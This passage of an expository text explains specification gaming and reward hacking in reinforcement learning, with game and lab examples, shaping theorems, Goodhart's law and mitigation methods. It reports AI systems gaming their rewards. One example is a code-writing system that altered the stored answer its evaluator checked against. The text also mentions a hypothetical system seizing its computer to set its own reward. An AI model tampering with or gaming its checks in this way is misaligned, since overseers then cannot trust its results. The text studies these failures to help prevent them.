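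### Moves that nobody meant to allow

Another agent in the same experiment found a fault in Q\*bert. After completing the first level, it jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second round, but the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million within the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC that this "certainly doesn't look right" but that he did not expect the arcade version to do the same. His remarks appear in Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive*.

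The trick was much less reliable than the high score suggests. The team tested the final network in 30 games with slightly different starts, and 22 of them ended with a low score. The average over all 30 was 263,242. If the 22 low games averaged 10,000 points each, the other eight would have averaged about 960,000 and produced almost all of the points. Networks from two further training runs with the same algorithm averaged only 16,673 and 5,137.

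The algorithm, a form of evolutionary search, tried 798 variants of the network in each round and combined the 50 best. Each variant played only one game, so a lucky game could put it at the top of the ranking. This may help explain why the trick survived selection even though it failed nearly three times in four.

The StarCraft agents raised their reward by leaving the fighting to the game's built-in AI. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that this happened in early experiments without shaped rewards. The reward was rising, and the team thought its agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the units run out of the area where the agents could control them. The built-in AI then took over and fought fairly well.

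The reward measured what the designers wanted, so the problem was not in the reward. The designers repaired the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer intervened, and turned off a feature of the original game that makes idle units return fire automatically. Dharna and colleagues point out that the designers could have penalised agents for leaving the area instead, in which case the same behaviour would count as exploiting a flawed reward. Their classification therefore depends partly on which repair the designers choose.

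A NetHack agent found a stranger way to succeed at its task, which was to find the Oracle, a character several levels down, for a reward of 50. No method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. Klissarov and colleagues added a second reward to help the agent explore. They had a language model choose between pairs of game messages, such as reports of a kill or a collision with a wall, and trained a reward model on its choices. With both rewards, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games.

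Dharna and colleagues report that the agent had a 40% success rate without ever going down to the Oracle. It stayed on the first level and looked for a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. Eating the mold causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the software that checked for success recorded one.

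Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". Their language-model reward mostly produced sensible play when they used it alone, but when they combined it with the reward for finding the Oracle, the agent failed at the task. They suspect that the extra reward made the agent a better explorer, so it reached rare parts of the game that earlier agents never had. Krakovna and colleagues warn more generally that a weak algorithm may miss an intricate loophole and end up closer to the intended solution, so a mistake in the specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

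### Hide-and-seek

In one experiment, agents learned both widely admired tactics and ways to exploit faulty physics. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes how researchers at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with rooms, boxes and ramps. Agents could grab objects, move them and lock them in place. At each step, every hider received +1 if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team earned any reward at the start of a game, when the seekers had to stand still while the hiders prepared. Agents also lost points for going too far outside the play area, but they received no reward for using objects.

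Both teams learned by self-play with PPO. New tactics appeared in six phases, each of which put pressure on the other team to respond.

| Games played so far | Team | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | They push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter |
| About 100 million | Seekers | They move ramps to the shelter and climb over its walls |
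| About 110 million | Hiders | They take the ramps away and lock them before the seekers can move |
| About 380 million | Seekers | They ride on top of boxes to reach the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | They lock every box before building the shelter |

The researchers expected the hiders' defence against ramps to be the last phase, but about 270 million games later, the seekers found a way around it. They dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the shelter. The team called this box surfing.

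In the simulation, an agent's movement command applied a force to its body whether or not it was touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held on to it could move the box too. A real person can't move a box this way, because a steady push has to come from the ground. This shortcut in the physics had made no visible difference until an agent stood on something it could also grab.

In *emergent tool use*, OpenAI's post about the experiment, the researchers say they did not know their environment supported some of the strategies. They add that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics in unintended ways. Dharna and colleagues describe two more examples. Some hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the outer wall and the seekers could not use it. In versions of the game without outer walls, hiders held an object between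 themselves and the seekers and ran away for ever.

Pushing a ramp through the wall and locking it both take it away from the seekers, so both earn the same reward, though observers admired the locking as sensible planning. The algorithm had no information about which tactic made physical sense. Both kinds of tactic also took a great deal of play to appear. When the researchers updated the policies from smaller batches of experience, agents in two of the settings they tried never learned to defend against ramps in the time allowed.

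### A fusion reactor

Outside games, an unwanted solution can damage equipment. A tokamak is a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. Engineers normally run the coils with controllers they have refined over many years. Researchers at DeepMind, working with the Swiss Plasma Center, trained a neural network to control them instead, and the first time it succeeded, it kept the plasma stable for two seconds.

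Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that the controller had used coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. An engineer would have ruled this out because of the strain, but nobody had given the agent that constraint. The physicists agreed that it was a new control strategy but asked the team not to use it again, because they feared it would eventually break the machine. The team removed those coils from the agent's control and retrained it, and the new controller kept the plasma stable without the strain.

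Removing the coils was a simple fix, but it also stopped the agent from using them gently. Penalising strain in the reward would have allowed gentle use, but the team would have had to decide how much strain to accept for a given gain in stability. An agent could also have exploited any mistake in that decision.

### Whether the behaviour itself marks an exploit

The fusion controller and the surfing seekers do not fit the definition of an exploit neatly, because the plasma was stable and the seekers did reach the hiders. Their behaviour counts as an exploit only if the intended task includes unwritten conditions, such as sparing the machine or moving as a physical body could. This reading is reasonable, since people rely on unspoken conditions whenever they ask each other for something. Whether the behaviour is an exploit then depends on what the designers would have said if asked beforehand.

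Speedrunners, who compete to finish a game as fast as possible, make this dependence explicit. Many use glitches to pass through walls or skip whole levels, and their communities often rank runs with and without glitches separately, so the same run can set a record in one ranking and be disqualified from the other. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about research. If someone only wants to know how well an algorithm can maximise an Atari score, it doesn't matter whether the agent used a loophole, and an unexpected one is even a good sign. But a loophole is a problem if they want the agent to do the task.

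Surprise, dependence on a malfunction and unreliability are not enough to identify an exploit without knowing what the designers intended. Exploits surprise their designers, but so did move 37. Some exploits depend on a malfunction, but the boat in the lagoon used only the ordinary rules of its game. The Q\*bert trick often failed, but so did the best Breakout agent in the same experiment, which used the familiar tunnelling tactic.

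Strange-looking play is also a poor guide to whether an agent is doing the intended task. In tests with *The NetHack Learning Environment*, agents trained on a reward for exploring got about as deep into the dungeon as those trained on the score, but with less in-game experience. Experienced human players sometimes delay gaining levels on purpose, because it keeps stronger enemies away early in the game, so the agents' lower experience doesn't necessarily mean they neglected to build up their character.

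A second measurement, of progress on the intended task, is more useful. If the score keeps rising while the boat never finishes or the NetHack character never goes deeper, the designers have good evidence of an exploit. If the agent trained in a simulation, they can also test it in the real environment. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play Doom inside a neural network's simulation of the game. It found a way of moving that prevented the simulated monsters from shooting, and it could put out fireballs as they formed. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained the agent, explained that such a policy usually fails in the actual game because it depends on situations that the simulation gets wrong.

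Someone still has to choose the second measurement or decide which version of the game is the real one. The Atari console version of Q\*bert imitates the arcade game, but it is also a game in its own right, and people have competed for high scores on such versions for decades. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from move 37 to a robot arm that earned its reward by flipping a block over instead of stacking it. They conclude that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

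Behaviour alone cannot show whether the label applies, but the label is not arbitrary. It depends on what the designers intended, which people can often establish before training begins. Clark and Amodei expected their boat to finish the race, so nobody disputes that it failed. Cases are harder when the designers never considered a possibility and so had no intention about it. OpenAI's team counted box surfing as one of the six phases of strategy and also gave it as an example of agents exploiting the physics. Calling such behaviour an exploit involves deciding afterwards what the task should have been.

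### Changing the score itself

In all these cases, the agent found a way to earn a high score without changing the scoring rule. An agent could also change the rule or the score it produces, which researchers call reward tampering. Designers usually assume that this is impossible. Krakovna and colleagues point out that any specification of a task has to exist physically, perhaps as a function on a computer or as preferences in a person's head, and that an agent acting in the world may be able to affect it. In their most extreme example, a very advanced system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its reward to a high value.

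An Atari agent that can only move a joystick has little opportunity to do this, but a program that writes programs has more. In DeepMind's FunSearch, a language model writes and revises code, and an automatic evaluator scores the results. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the system once found where the computer stored the correct answer used for checking, then altered that part of the memory to make the answer easier to match.

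The right fix depends on this distinction. A better scoring rule can remove the reason to circle a lagoon, but if the agent can replace the rule, even a perfect one is useless, and designers have to prevent the agent from changing it.

The hallucinating NetHack agent comes close to tampering. It changed the input to the success check, but not the check itself or the reward for passing it. The Q\*bert agent is harder to classify because nobody knows why its score rose. If its jumps caused the game to award ordinary points too often, it exploited a bug. If they overwrote the memory that holds the score, it tampered with the score by accident. Both would look the same on the screen, and training would reinforce them in the same way.

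### Exploits as a service to game makers

Agents that find loopholes are useful to game companies because players will look for loopholes too. At Electronic Arts, human playtesters look for unintended ways to beat the computer-controlled goalie in its ice hockey games, and they have to repeat the search after each change to the game. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to automate part of this work on a development version of NHL 26.

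Researchers trained an agent to attack the goalie one-on-one in a hockey video game. It received a reward for each goal, and smaller rewards for moving the puck closer to the net and for taking shots with a good chance of scoring. The agent used the same controls as a human player, could act only once every five frames, and had its stick movements smoothed. These limits kept it from relying on superhuman reactions, so that people could reproduce whatever it found.

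Ordinary reinforcement learning kept finding the same two shots. In 20 independent training runs, nine agents learned a snapshot from the left side of the goal and eleven learned a backhand from the right. If either shot was an exploit, the developers would probably have had to fix it before another run found anything new. Rerunning the same algorithm does little to broaden the search when two strategies clearly score highest.

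The team therefore changed the reward after each agent finished training. It recorded the agent's most common type of shot and average position over 100 goals. Later agents received no reward for scoring with the same type of shot from within two metres of that position, so they had to find another way to score. Ten rounds took 14 hours on a single PC, and thirty took 48 hours. In the longer experiment, 19 of the 30 agents found a strategy that scored at least 10% of the time, although only three of the last eleven did.

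When Fuchs and colleagues showed the results of their first experiment to the game's developers, six strategies matched exploits that human playtesters had already found in sessions lasting hours. The experiment used an old version of the game, from before the company fixed these exploits. The result is a useful check that the method can find exploits people already know about, but it doesn't show that the method finds ones they would miss. The company has not disclosed the six exploits, to avoid helping players use them.

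Some agents did surprise the researchers by scoring without shooting. The software recorded strategies only when an agent took a shot, so it missed these goals until the team corrected it. The two-metre rule also had a gap. One agent learned to shoot from either of two places, depending on where it started. About a third of its shots fell outside the forbidden circle around their average position, so later agents could still earn rewards for those shots.

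The method cannot distinguish an exploit from good hockey, since both reliably beat the goalie. Playtesters have to watch the strategies and decide which ones the game should allow. They also have to check every repair by hand, most reliably by trying the exploit again themselves. A new training run may miss an exploit that still works, because different runs find different strategies, and an old agent may fail merely because the goalie now moves slightly differently.

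## Why raising a score can lower what the score stands for

Raising the prize for finishing can stop a boat like the one in CoastRunners from circling, but how large the prize must be depends on the discount factor. Suppose the designers of another invented boat race want the boat to finish. Finishing takes 100 steps, earns 50 points and ends the run. A loop of targets near the start earns 3 points every 10 steps for as long as the boat stays there.

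After discounting, finishing is worth 50γ¹⁰⁰, and circling for ever is worth

3γ¹⁰ + 3γ²⁰ + 3γ³⁰ + … = 3γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰)

With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop is worth about 28.4 and finishing is worth only 18.3, so an agent that learns well will circle. Finishing would be worth more than the loop only if the prize exceeded about 77.5 points, or about 330 with a discount factor of 0.999.

| Discount factor | Value of finishing for 50 points | Value of circling | Prize at which finishing becomes better |
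|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 1.6 | about 60,500 |
| 0.99 | 18.3 | 28.4 | 77.5 |
| 0.999 | 45.2 | 298 | 330 |
| 0.9999 | 49.5 | 2,998 | 3,029 |

The prize needed to make the agent finish instead of circling is lowest at a discount factor of about 0.99. A very short-sighted agent circles because a finish line 100 steps away hardly counts for it. Above 0.99, the finish counts almost in full, but so do hundreds of future laps. A more far-sighted agent can therefore need a larger prize, and agents in long games need to be far-sighted to learn at all. Raising the prize also works only if the designers already know about the loop and how many points it gives.

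### Rewards for making progress

Designers can create such loops themselves when they add rewards to speed up learning. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

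*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), illustrates the fault with a row of four positions and a goal beyond the last. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, moving forward and then back earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, so an agent that does not discount future points can raise its score indefinitely by repeating the two moves. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every move away from the goal, the two moves together lose 2 points, as they did before the designer added anything.

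Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this repair into a theorem in 1999. The designer gives every state s of the game a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that a policy is best with this extra reward if and only if it is best without it. This is true whatever potentials the designer chooses, except that the end of the game needs separate treatment when there is no discounting.

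The proof becomes clear when we add up the extra rewards over a run. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

In this telescoping sum, each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential is zero once the game has ended, or if the run continues for ever and discounting shrinks the last term to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀) whatever route the agent took. Going round a loop therefore cannot increase this total. Every policy's return from that starting state shifts by the same amount, so the policies keep the same ranking. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) also gives the converse, that a reward must have this form if it adds up to the same total along every endless route from a given start.

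The points for targets in the invented race do not have this form. After one lap the boat is back where it started and the targets have reappeared, so the potential is the same as before, yet the boat has gained 3 points. To fix this, the designers would have to take each point back when its target reappears. The StarCraft reward for damage had the same fault, because agents lost no points when a shield grew back.

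The theorem guarantees only that the shaping preserves the best policy under the designers' original reward. If circling is already the best policy under that reward, it will still be the best policy with shaping. The theorem also does not cover how quickly an agent will find that policy.

A good choice of potentials can make learning very fast. In the three-room game with the coin and the chest, suppose each room's potential is its long-run value, which is 8.1 for the Courtyard, 9 for the Corridor and 10 for the Treasury, and the potential is 0 once the run has ended. In the Courtyard, taking the coin then earns 1 − 8.1 = −7.1, while going through the gate earns 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. In the other rooms, the right choice also earns 0 and the wrong one loses points immediately. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate, and breaks ties by chance, makes each mistake at most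 once, so it opens the chest by its fourth run at the latest. But the designer had to solve the game first to know these potentials.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows that, for the kind of learner in the three-room game, potential-based rewards have the same effect as adding Φ to the agent's starting estimates and leaving the rewards alone. A bad potential therefore gives the agent bad starting estimates, and if these are too low, the time it needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The practical gain may also be modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that a humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with such rewards, although it was much less sensitive to how large the designers made them.

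### When a proxy cannot be exploited

The shaping theorem assumes that the original reward is right, but designers often have only a proxy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to raise a proxy. They compare it with a "true reward", a number that expresses exactly what the designers want. The two rewards are hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. Otherwise they are unhackable, and raising the proxy return never lowers the true return.

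"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, meaning the robot can raise its score while lowering the value to the owner. Cleaning the attic scores more than cleaning the other two rooms together, though the owner values those two rooms more. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy is unhackable. It may give equal scores to outcomes the owner values differently, but it never gives a worse outcome a higher score than a better one.

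A small change in the owner's values can bring the proxy into conflict with them. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for each room cleaned, while the owner values a clean attic at 1 point, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 2. A higher proxy score then always means a better result for the owner. But if the kitchen is worth 3 points to the owner, switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom raises the proxy score from 1 to 2 and lowers the value to the owner from 3 to 2.5.

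The safe example, in which the proxy leaves out the kitchen, stops being safe if the robot can choose at random whether to clean each room. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

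Skalse and colleagues prove that this almost always happens. Their theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. If policies may choose at random, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable over the set of all policies only if either one of them gives every policy the same return, and is therefore useless as a guide, or the two rank all policies identically. Multiplying the true reward by a positive number or applying potential-based shaping preserves the ranking, but omitting or rounding parts of the reward generally does not.

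A short argument explains why there is so little room between these cases. If the best or worst policy differs between the two rewards, they already conflict. Suppose the best and worst policies are the same under both, but a third policy lies 30% of the way from worst to best on the proxy and 60% on the true reward. An agent could toss a weighted coin before each run and play the best policy 45% of the time and the worst otherwise. Its average return would lie 45% of the way up on both rewards, which is higher than the third policy on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The rewards avoid this conflict only if every policy lies the same fraction of the way from worst to best on both. The same result holds for policies that randomise at each step instead of once per run, but the proof is harder.

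The theorem still applies if we consider only policies whose proxy return is within some fixed margin of the best, or only those that nearly always take the same action in a given situation. It does not apply to a finite list of policies, such as all those that never choose at random. Any such list with at least two policies that behave differently has a useful proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. The robot's attic-and-bedroom proxy is an example. This exception rarely helps with game-playing agents, because PPO and similar methods do not limit training to a finite list of policies.

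The theorem shows only that a harmful switch exists, not that training will make it. For example, a robot that maximises the attic-and-bedroom proxy cleans both rooms and does no harm. The definition also counts policies with a high true return and a low proxy return, which an agent trained on the proxy would be unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict for these reasons. Their result still rules out a general guarantee for imperfect proxies, so any assurance must come from limiting the policies or the training.

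### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives exams as an example. Marks usually reflect what students know, but a student under enough pressure to get good marks may cheat.

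David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways in which this happens, and most of them have already turned up in games.

- **Regressional:** a high score is partly skill and partly luck, so selecting the highest scores also selects luck. The unreliable Q\*bert trick may have survived selection this way.
- **Extremal:** the proxy and the goal go together over the usual range and separate at the extremes. In a race with targets along the course, more points usually mean more progress, but the highest totals belong to boats that circle.
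- **Causal:** the proxy accompanies success without producing it. Strong NetHack players get deep into the dungeon, but going deeper does not make a player strong, as the agent that hurried down too early showed.
- **Adversarial:** someone with other aims manipulates the measure. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants in order to look more selective and rise in the rankings.

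These problems need different fixes. Testing every network over thirty games would have removed much of the luck in the Q\*bert results, but more testing on points alone would not have got the boat out of the lagoon.

### More training, better agents

If a proxy fails mainly at the extremes, the harm should grow with the agent's ability to reach them. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in 2022 by writing flawed rewards for several environments and varying the agents' capability, for example by changing the size of the network and the length of training. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Skalse and colleagues report that optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the study's nine settings. In some cases the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then suddenly collapsed, so good results early in training did not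 predict the collapse.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in thousands of small artificial environments, including grids, branching trees and random networks of states. They drew a true reward at random, constructed proxies at increasing distances from it, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. At zero pressure the policy acts at random, and at full pressure it takes only the actions that are best under the proxy. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as the pressure increased. This shows that the effect can occur without an unusual game or a careless designer, but because the rewards were random, the percentage doesn't indicate how often real game scores fail.

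The drop tended to be larger when the proxy was further from the true reward. It was also larger for more far-sighted agents, as in the boat race, although the discount factor explained at most about 1% of the variation.

One explanation is geometric, and a boat that has three minutes to act illustrates it. At first the boat drifts for all three. Each minute of racing earns 1 point and each minute of hitting targets earns 2, but the designers care only about the racing. The quickest way to raise the score is to replace drifting with both activities, adding two minutes of hitting targets for every minute of racing. When no drifting is left, the boat races for one minute and hits targets for two, and scores 5. From then on, it can raise its score only by replacing racing with hitting targets, which it does until it scores 6 and no longer races.

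| Stage | Racing (minutes) | Targets (minutes) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Idle time used up | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Fully optimised | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The true objective improves while there is slack, and the conflict appears when the slack runs out. If a minute of targets earned only half a point, the boat would first reach two minutes of racing and one of targets, then give up the targets and race for all three. A small error in the proxy can therefore be harmless, while a slightly larger one can send the agent to the opposite extreme. In a real game, the agent trades off many more activities and reaches many such limits in turn, and it may go the wrong way at each one.

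Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to decide when to stop training. They measure how much the score rises for a given amount of change in behaviour, and stop when this rate falls below a cut-off. They calculate the cut-off from the largest angle the designers think there could be between the proxy and the true reward. In the example with 2-point targets, the rate falls from 2.24 to 0.71 when the idle time runs out. The cut-off is 2.0, so training stops with one minute of racing intact.

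The same caution stops training too early when the proxy is better than the designers can be sure of. With half-point targets, the rate falls from 1.12 to 0.35, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, so training stops at two minutes of racing although continuing would have reached three. In the experiments, stopping early prevented the drop every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee also depends on the designers' estimate of the angle. If the proxy is further from the true reward than they thought, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

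### Asking people, and forbidding what they know about

Designers can also pause when further gains in the proxy might be harmful, and get a more accurate reward before continuing. Karwowski and colleagues describe this procedure and prove that it ends at the best policy if the successive rewards come arbitrarily close to the true reward, though people can rarely provide such rewards for a whole game.

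People usually compare examples of behaviour, and a network learns to predict which ones they prefer. Its prediction serves as the reward. This avoids writing a formula for good play, but the learned reward is another proxy, and it may be accurate only for the kinds of behaviour people have judged, which the agent moves away from as it improves. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found the same rise and fall with learned rewards for language models, and a gentler fall when the reward network was larger or had more data. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend checking the resulting policy before anyone uses it. Human feedback therefore works best if people keep judging new behaviour as it appears, and if they can tell from what they see whether the agent has done the task.

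Designers can penalise an exploit they already know about. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a five-by-five room with four dirty cells and a bin. A robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. The proxy is a cheap sensor that counts the cells that look clean, up to 24. The true reward counts the loads of dirt that reach the bin.

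Osei first compared two hand-written policies over 20 random layouts, one that covered all the dirt and one that delivered it. They averaged nearly the same on the sensor, 24.0 for covering and 23.9 for delivering, but the true reward was 0 for covering and 3.6 for delivering. Covering takes one action and a delivery takes a whole sequence, so a learning agent is much more likely to discover covering first. An agent trained for 500 episodes on the sensor's readings finished with a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0.

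A second agent lost points for covering dirt and for ending the run with an undelivered load. It also scored 23 on the sensor, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four loads. The penalty fits this room exactly, because every cell that stops looking dirty adds either one delivery or one penalised event:

rise in the sensor's count = deliveries + penalised events

If the designers allow at most K penalised events, the rise in the count can exceed the number of deliveries by at most K. Osei proved this but did not train an agent under such a hard limit. The reported check of the equation also contains an error. A room with four dirty cells starts with a count of 20, so both agents raised it by 3, but the check uses a rise of only 2 for the first agent. With either figure, the first agent made no deliveries.

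The agents differed in more than the penalty. The second trained for 800 episodes, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards the first agent's even though the penalty was still in place. The penalty made honest cleaning the better choice, but the agent apparently also needed the demonstrations to learn how to do it.

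The exact guarantee depends on a complete list of exploits, which Osei could draw up because the room was so simple. Nobody at OpenAI could have listed box surfing before the seekers in hide-and-seek discovered it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object more broadly in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints move the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good constraints and deciding how much each should count.

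### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose a remedy that does not need a list. They start with a base policy, an existing way of acting that the designers consider acceptable. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising such a proxy produces a lower true return than the base policy.

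One test is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward rises as total commuting time falls, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. An agent trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that cars on the highway moved freely while those on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so ordinary traffic gave almost no evidence of how average speed and commuting time would be related if they did.

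Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy which stays close enough to the base policy avoids this. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]

where D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how differently the two policies behave. For everything the new policy does, it takes the ratio of how often the new policy does it to how often the base policy does, subtracts 1, and averages the results over the new policy's behaviour. The theorem requires that the new policy never does anything the base policy would never do.

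With a correlation of 0.6, the square root of 1 − r² is 0.8. If a policy gains 1 on the proxy with a divergence of 1, its true gain is at least (1 − 0.8)/0.6, or about 0.33. With a divergence of 4, the lower bound for the same proxy gain is −1, so the policy may be worse than the one the designers started with. Training therefore subtracts a penalty for divergence from the proxy return.

The penalty's effect depends on what it compares. One version compares the actions the two policies would take in each situation. Another compares how often each combination of situation and action occurs under the two policies. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked similar to the base policy when compared action by action, but it gradually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.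 The table gives the median true return, in thousands, for two of the five environments. Higher is better.

| Training | Traffic | Diabetes treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a penalty on different actions | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Proxy with a penalty on different situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

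Agents trained with the stronger penalty did most of as well as an agent could by training on the true reward. But these results use the best strength for each penalty, and finding it requires knowing the true return. A designer who doesn't know the true return would have to estimate the correlation and rely on the theorem. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the stronger penalty worked well over a wider range of strengths, so a wrong estimate does less harm.

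Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, get a better guarantee from the same information. They consider every possible true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy, work out which one would be worst for the current policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible against it. The worst case has an exact formula:

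true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(D − proxy gain²)

In the example with a divergence of 1, this guarantees a true gain of 0.6 instead of 0.33. With a divergence of 4, the worst case is still a loss, but it shrinks from 1 to about 0.79. Across five environments, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method, and higher and steadier average returns over a large range of correlations. When they know which features the true reward depends on, they can also identify which ones would do the most damage if the proxy had them wrong. The guarantee requires a correct estimate of the correlation, and it does not cover situations that the base policy never visits, where the worst possible reward can be arbitrarily bad.

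Both methods therefore discourage unfamiliar behaviour, which limits what an agent can discover. Suppose the base policy is human play, and an agent that plays 100 moves a game always makes one move as rare among humans as AlphaGo's move 37, about 1 in 10,000. Even if the agent and humans reach the position equally often, that move adds about 100 to the divergence, because it makes up a hundredth of the agent's play and is 10,000 times as common as in human play. With a correlation of 0.6, the agent would need a proxy gain of about 8 standard deviations before either formula guaranteed any improvement. In Go, where winning is the intended task, penalising this divergence would only have discouraged a good move. In a boat race, the same penalty would discourage circling, and designers cannot tell from the divergence alone which case they are in.

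## What an agent knows when it has found a strategy

When an agent digs a tunnel through the wall in Breakout, an observer may say that it has discovered tunnelling. This could mean only that the agent's play matches the strategy. It could also mean that the agent represents the strategy, so that something inside it keeps track of tunnels and guides its play when the board changes. The strongest reading is that the agent can explain why tunnels are worth digging.

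Each claim needs its own test. Researchers can check behaviour just by watching ordinary games and counting how often the agent's actions fit the strategy. To check representation, they have to change the game so that the same strategy requires a different action, for example by moving a half-finished tunnel to the other side of the wall. They can also look for a plan inside the network, alter it, and see whether the agent follows the altered plan.

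The physicist David Deutsch does not call a program creative unless it has explanatory knowledge. Game-playing agents output moves without giving reasons, so a fairer test is whether people can extract something from the network that a player can learn and use. An explanation passes if someone who learns it does better in situations that are new to them.

### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. If the ball gets through a gap, it bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall and removes many bricks before it comes down. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described an agent, DQN, that learned to play from the screen and the score. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, DQN beat earlier learning methods in 43 of 49 Atari games, sometimes with "surprisingly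 far-sighted strategies". In Breakout, it dug a tunnel at one end of the wall and sent the ball through it to the top.

An agent can learn to tunnel without a concept of a tunnel. Suppose it removes a brick every ten steps in ordinary play, and one every two steps while the ball is behind the wall. If each brick counts as 1 point and the discount factor is 0.99, twenty bricks have a discounted value of 8.2 points at the slower rate and 16.3 at the faster one. Training passes that difference back to the shots that opened the gap, as it passed the value of the chest back to the gate in the three-room game. The agent would tunnel on the usual board whether it had learned something general about gaps or only a set of shots that lead to high scores.

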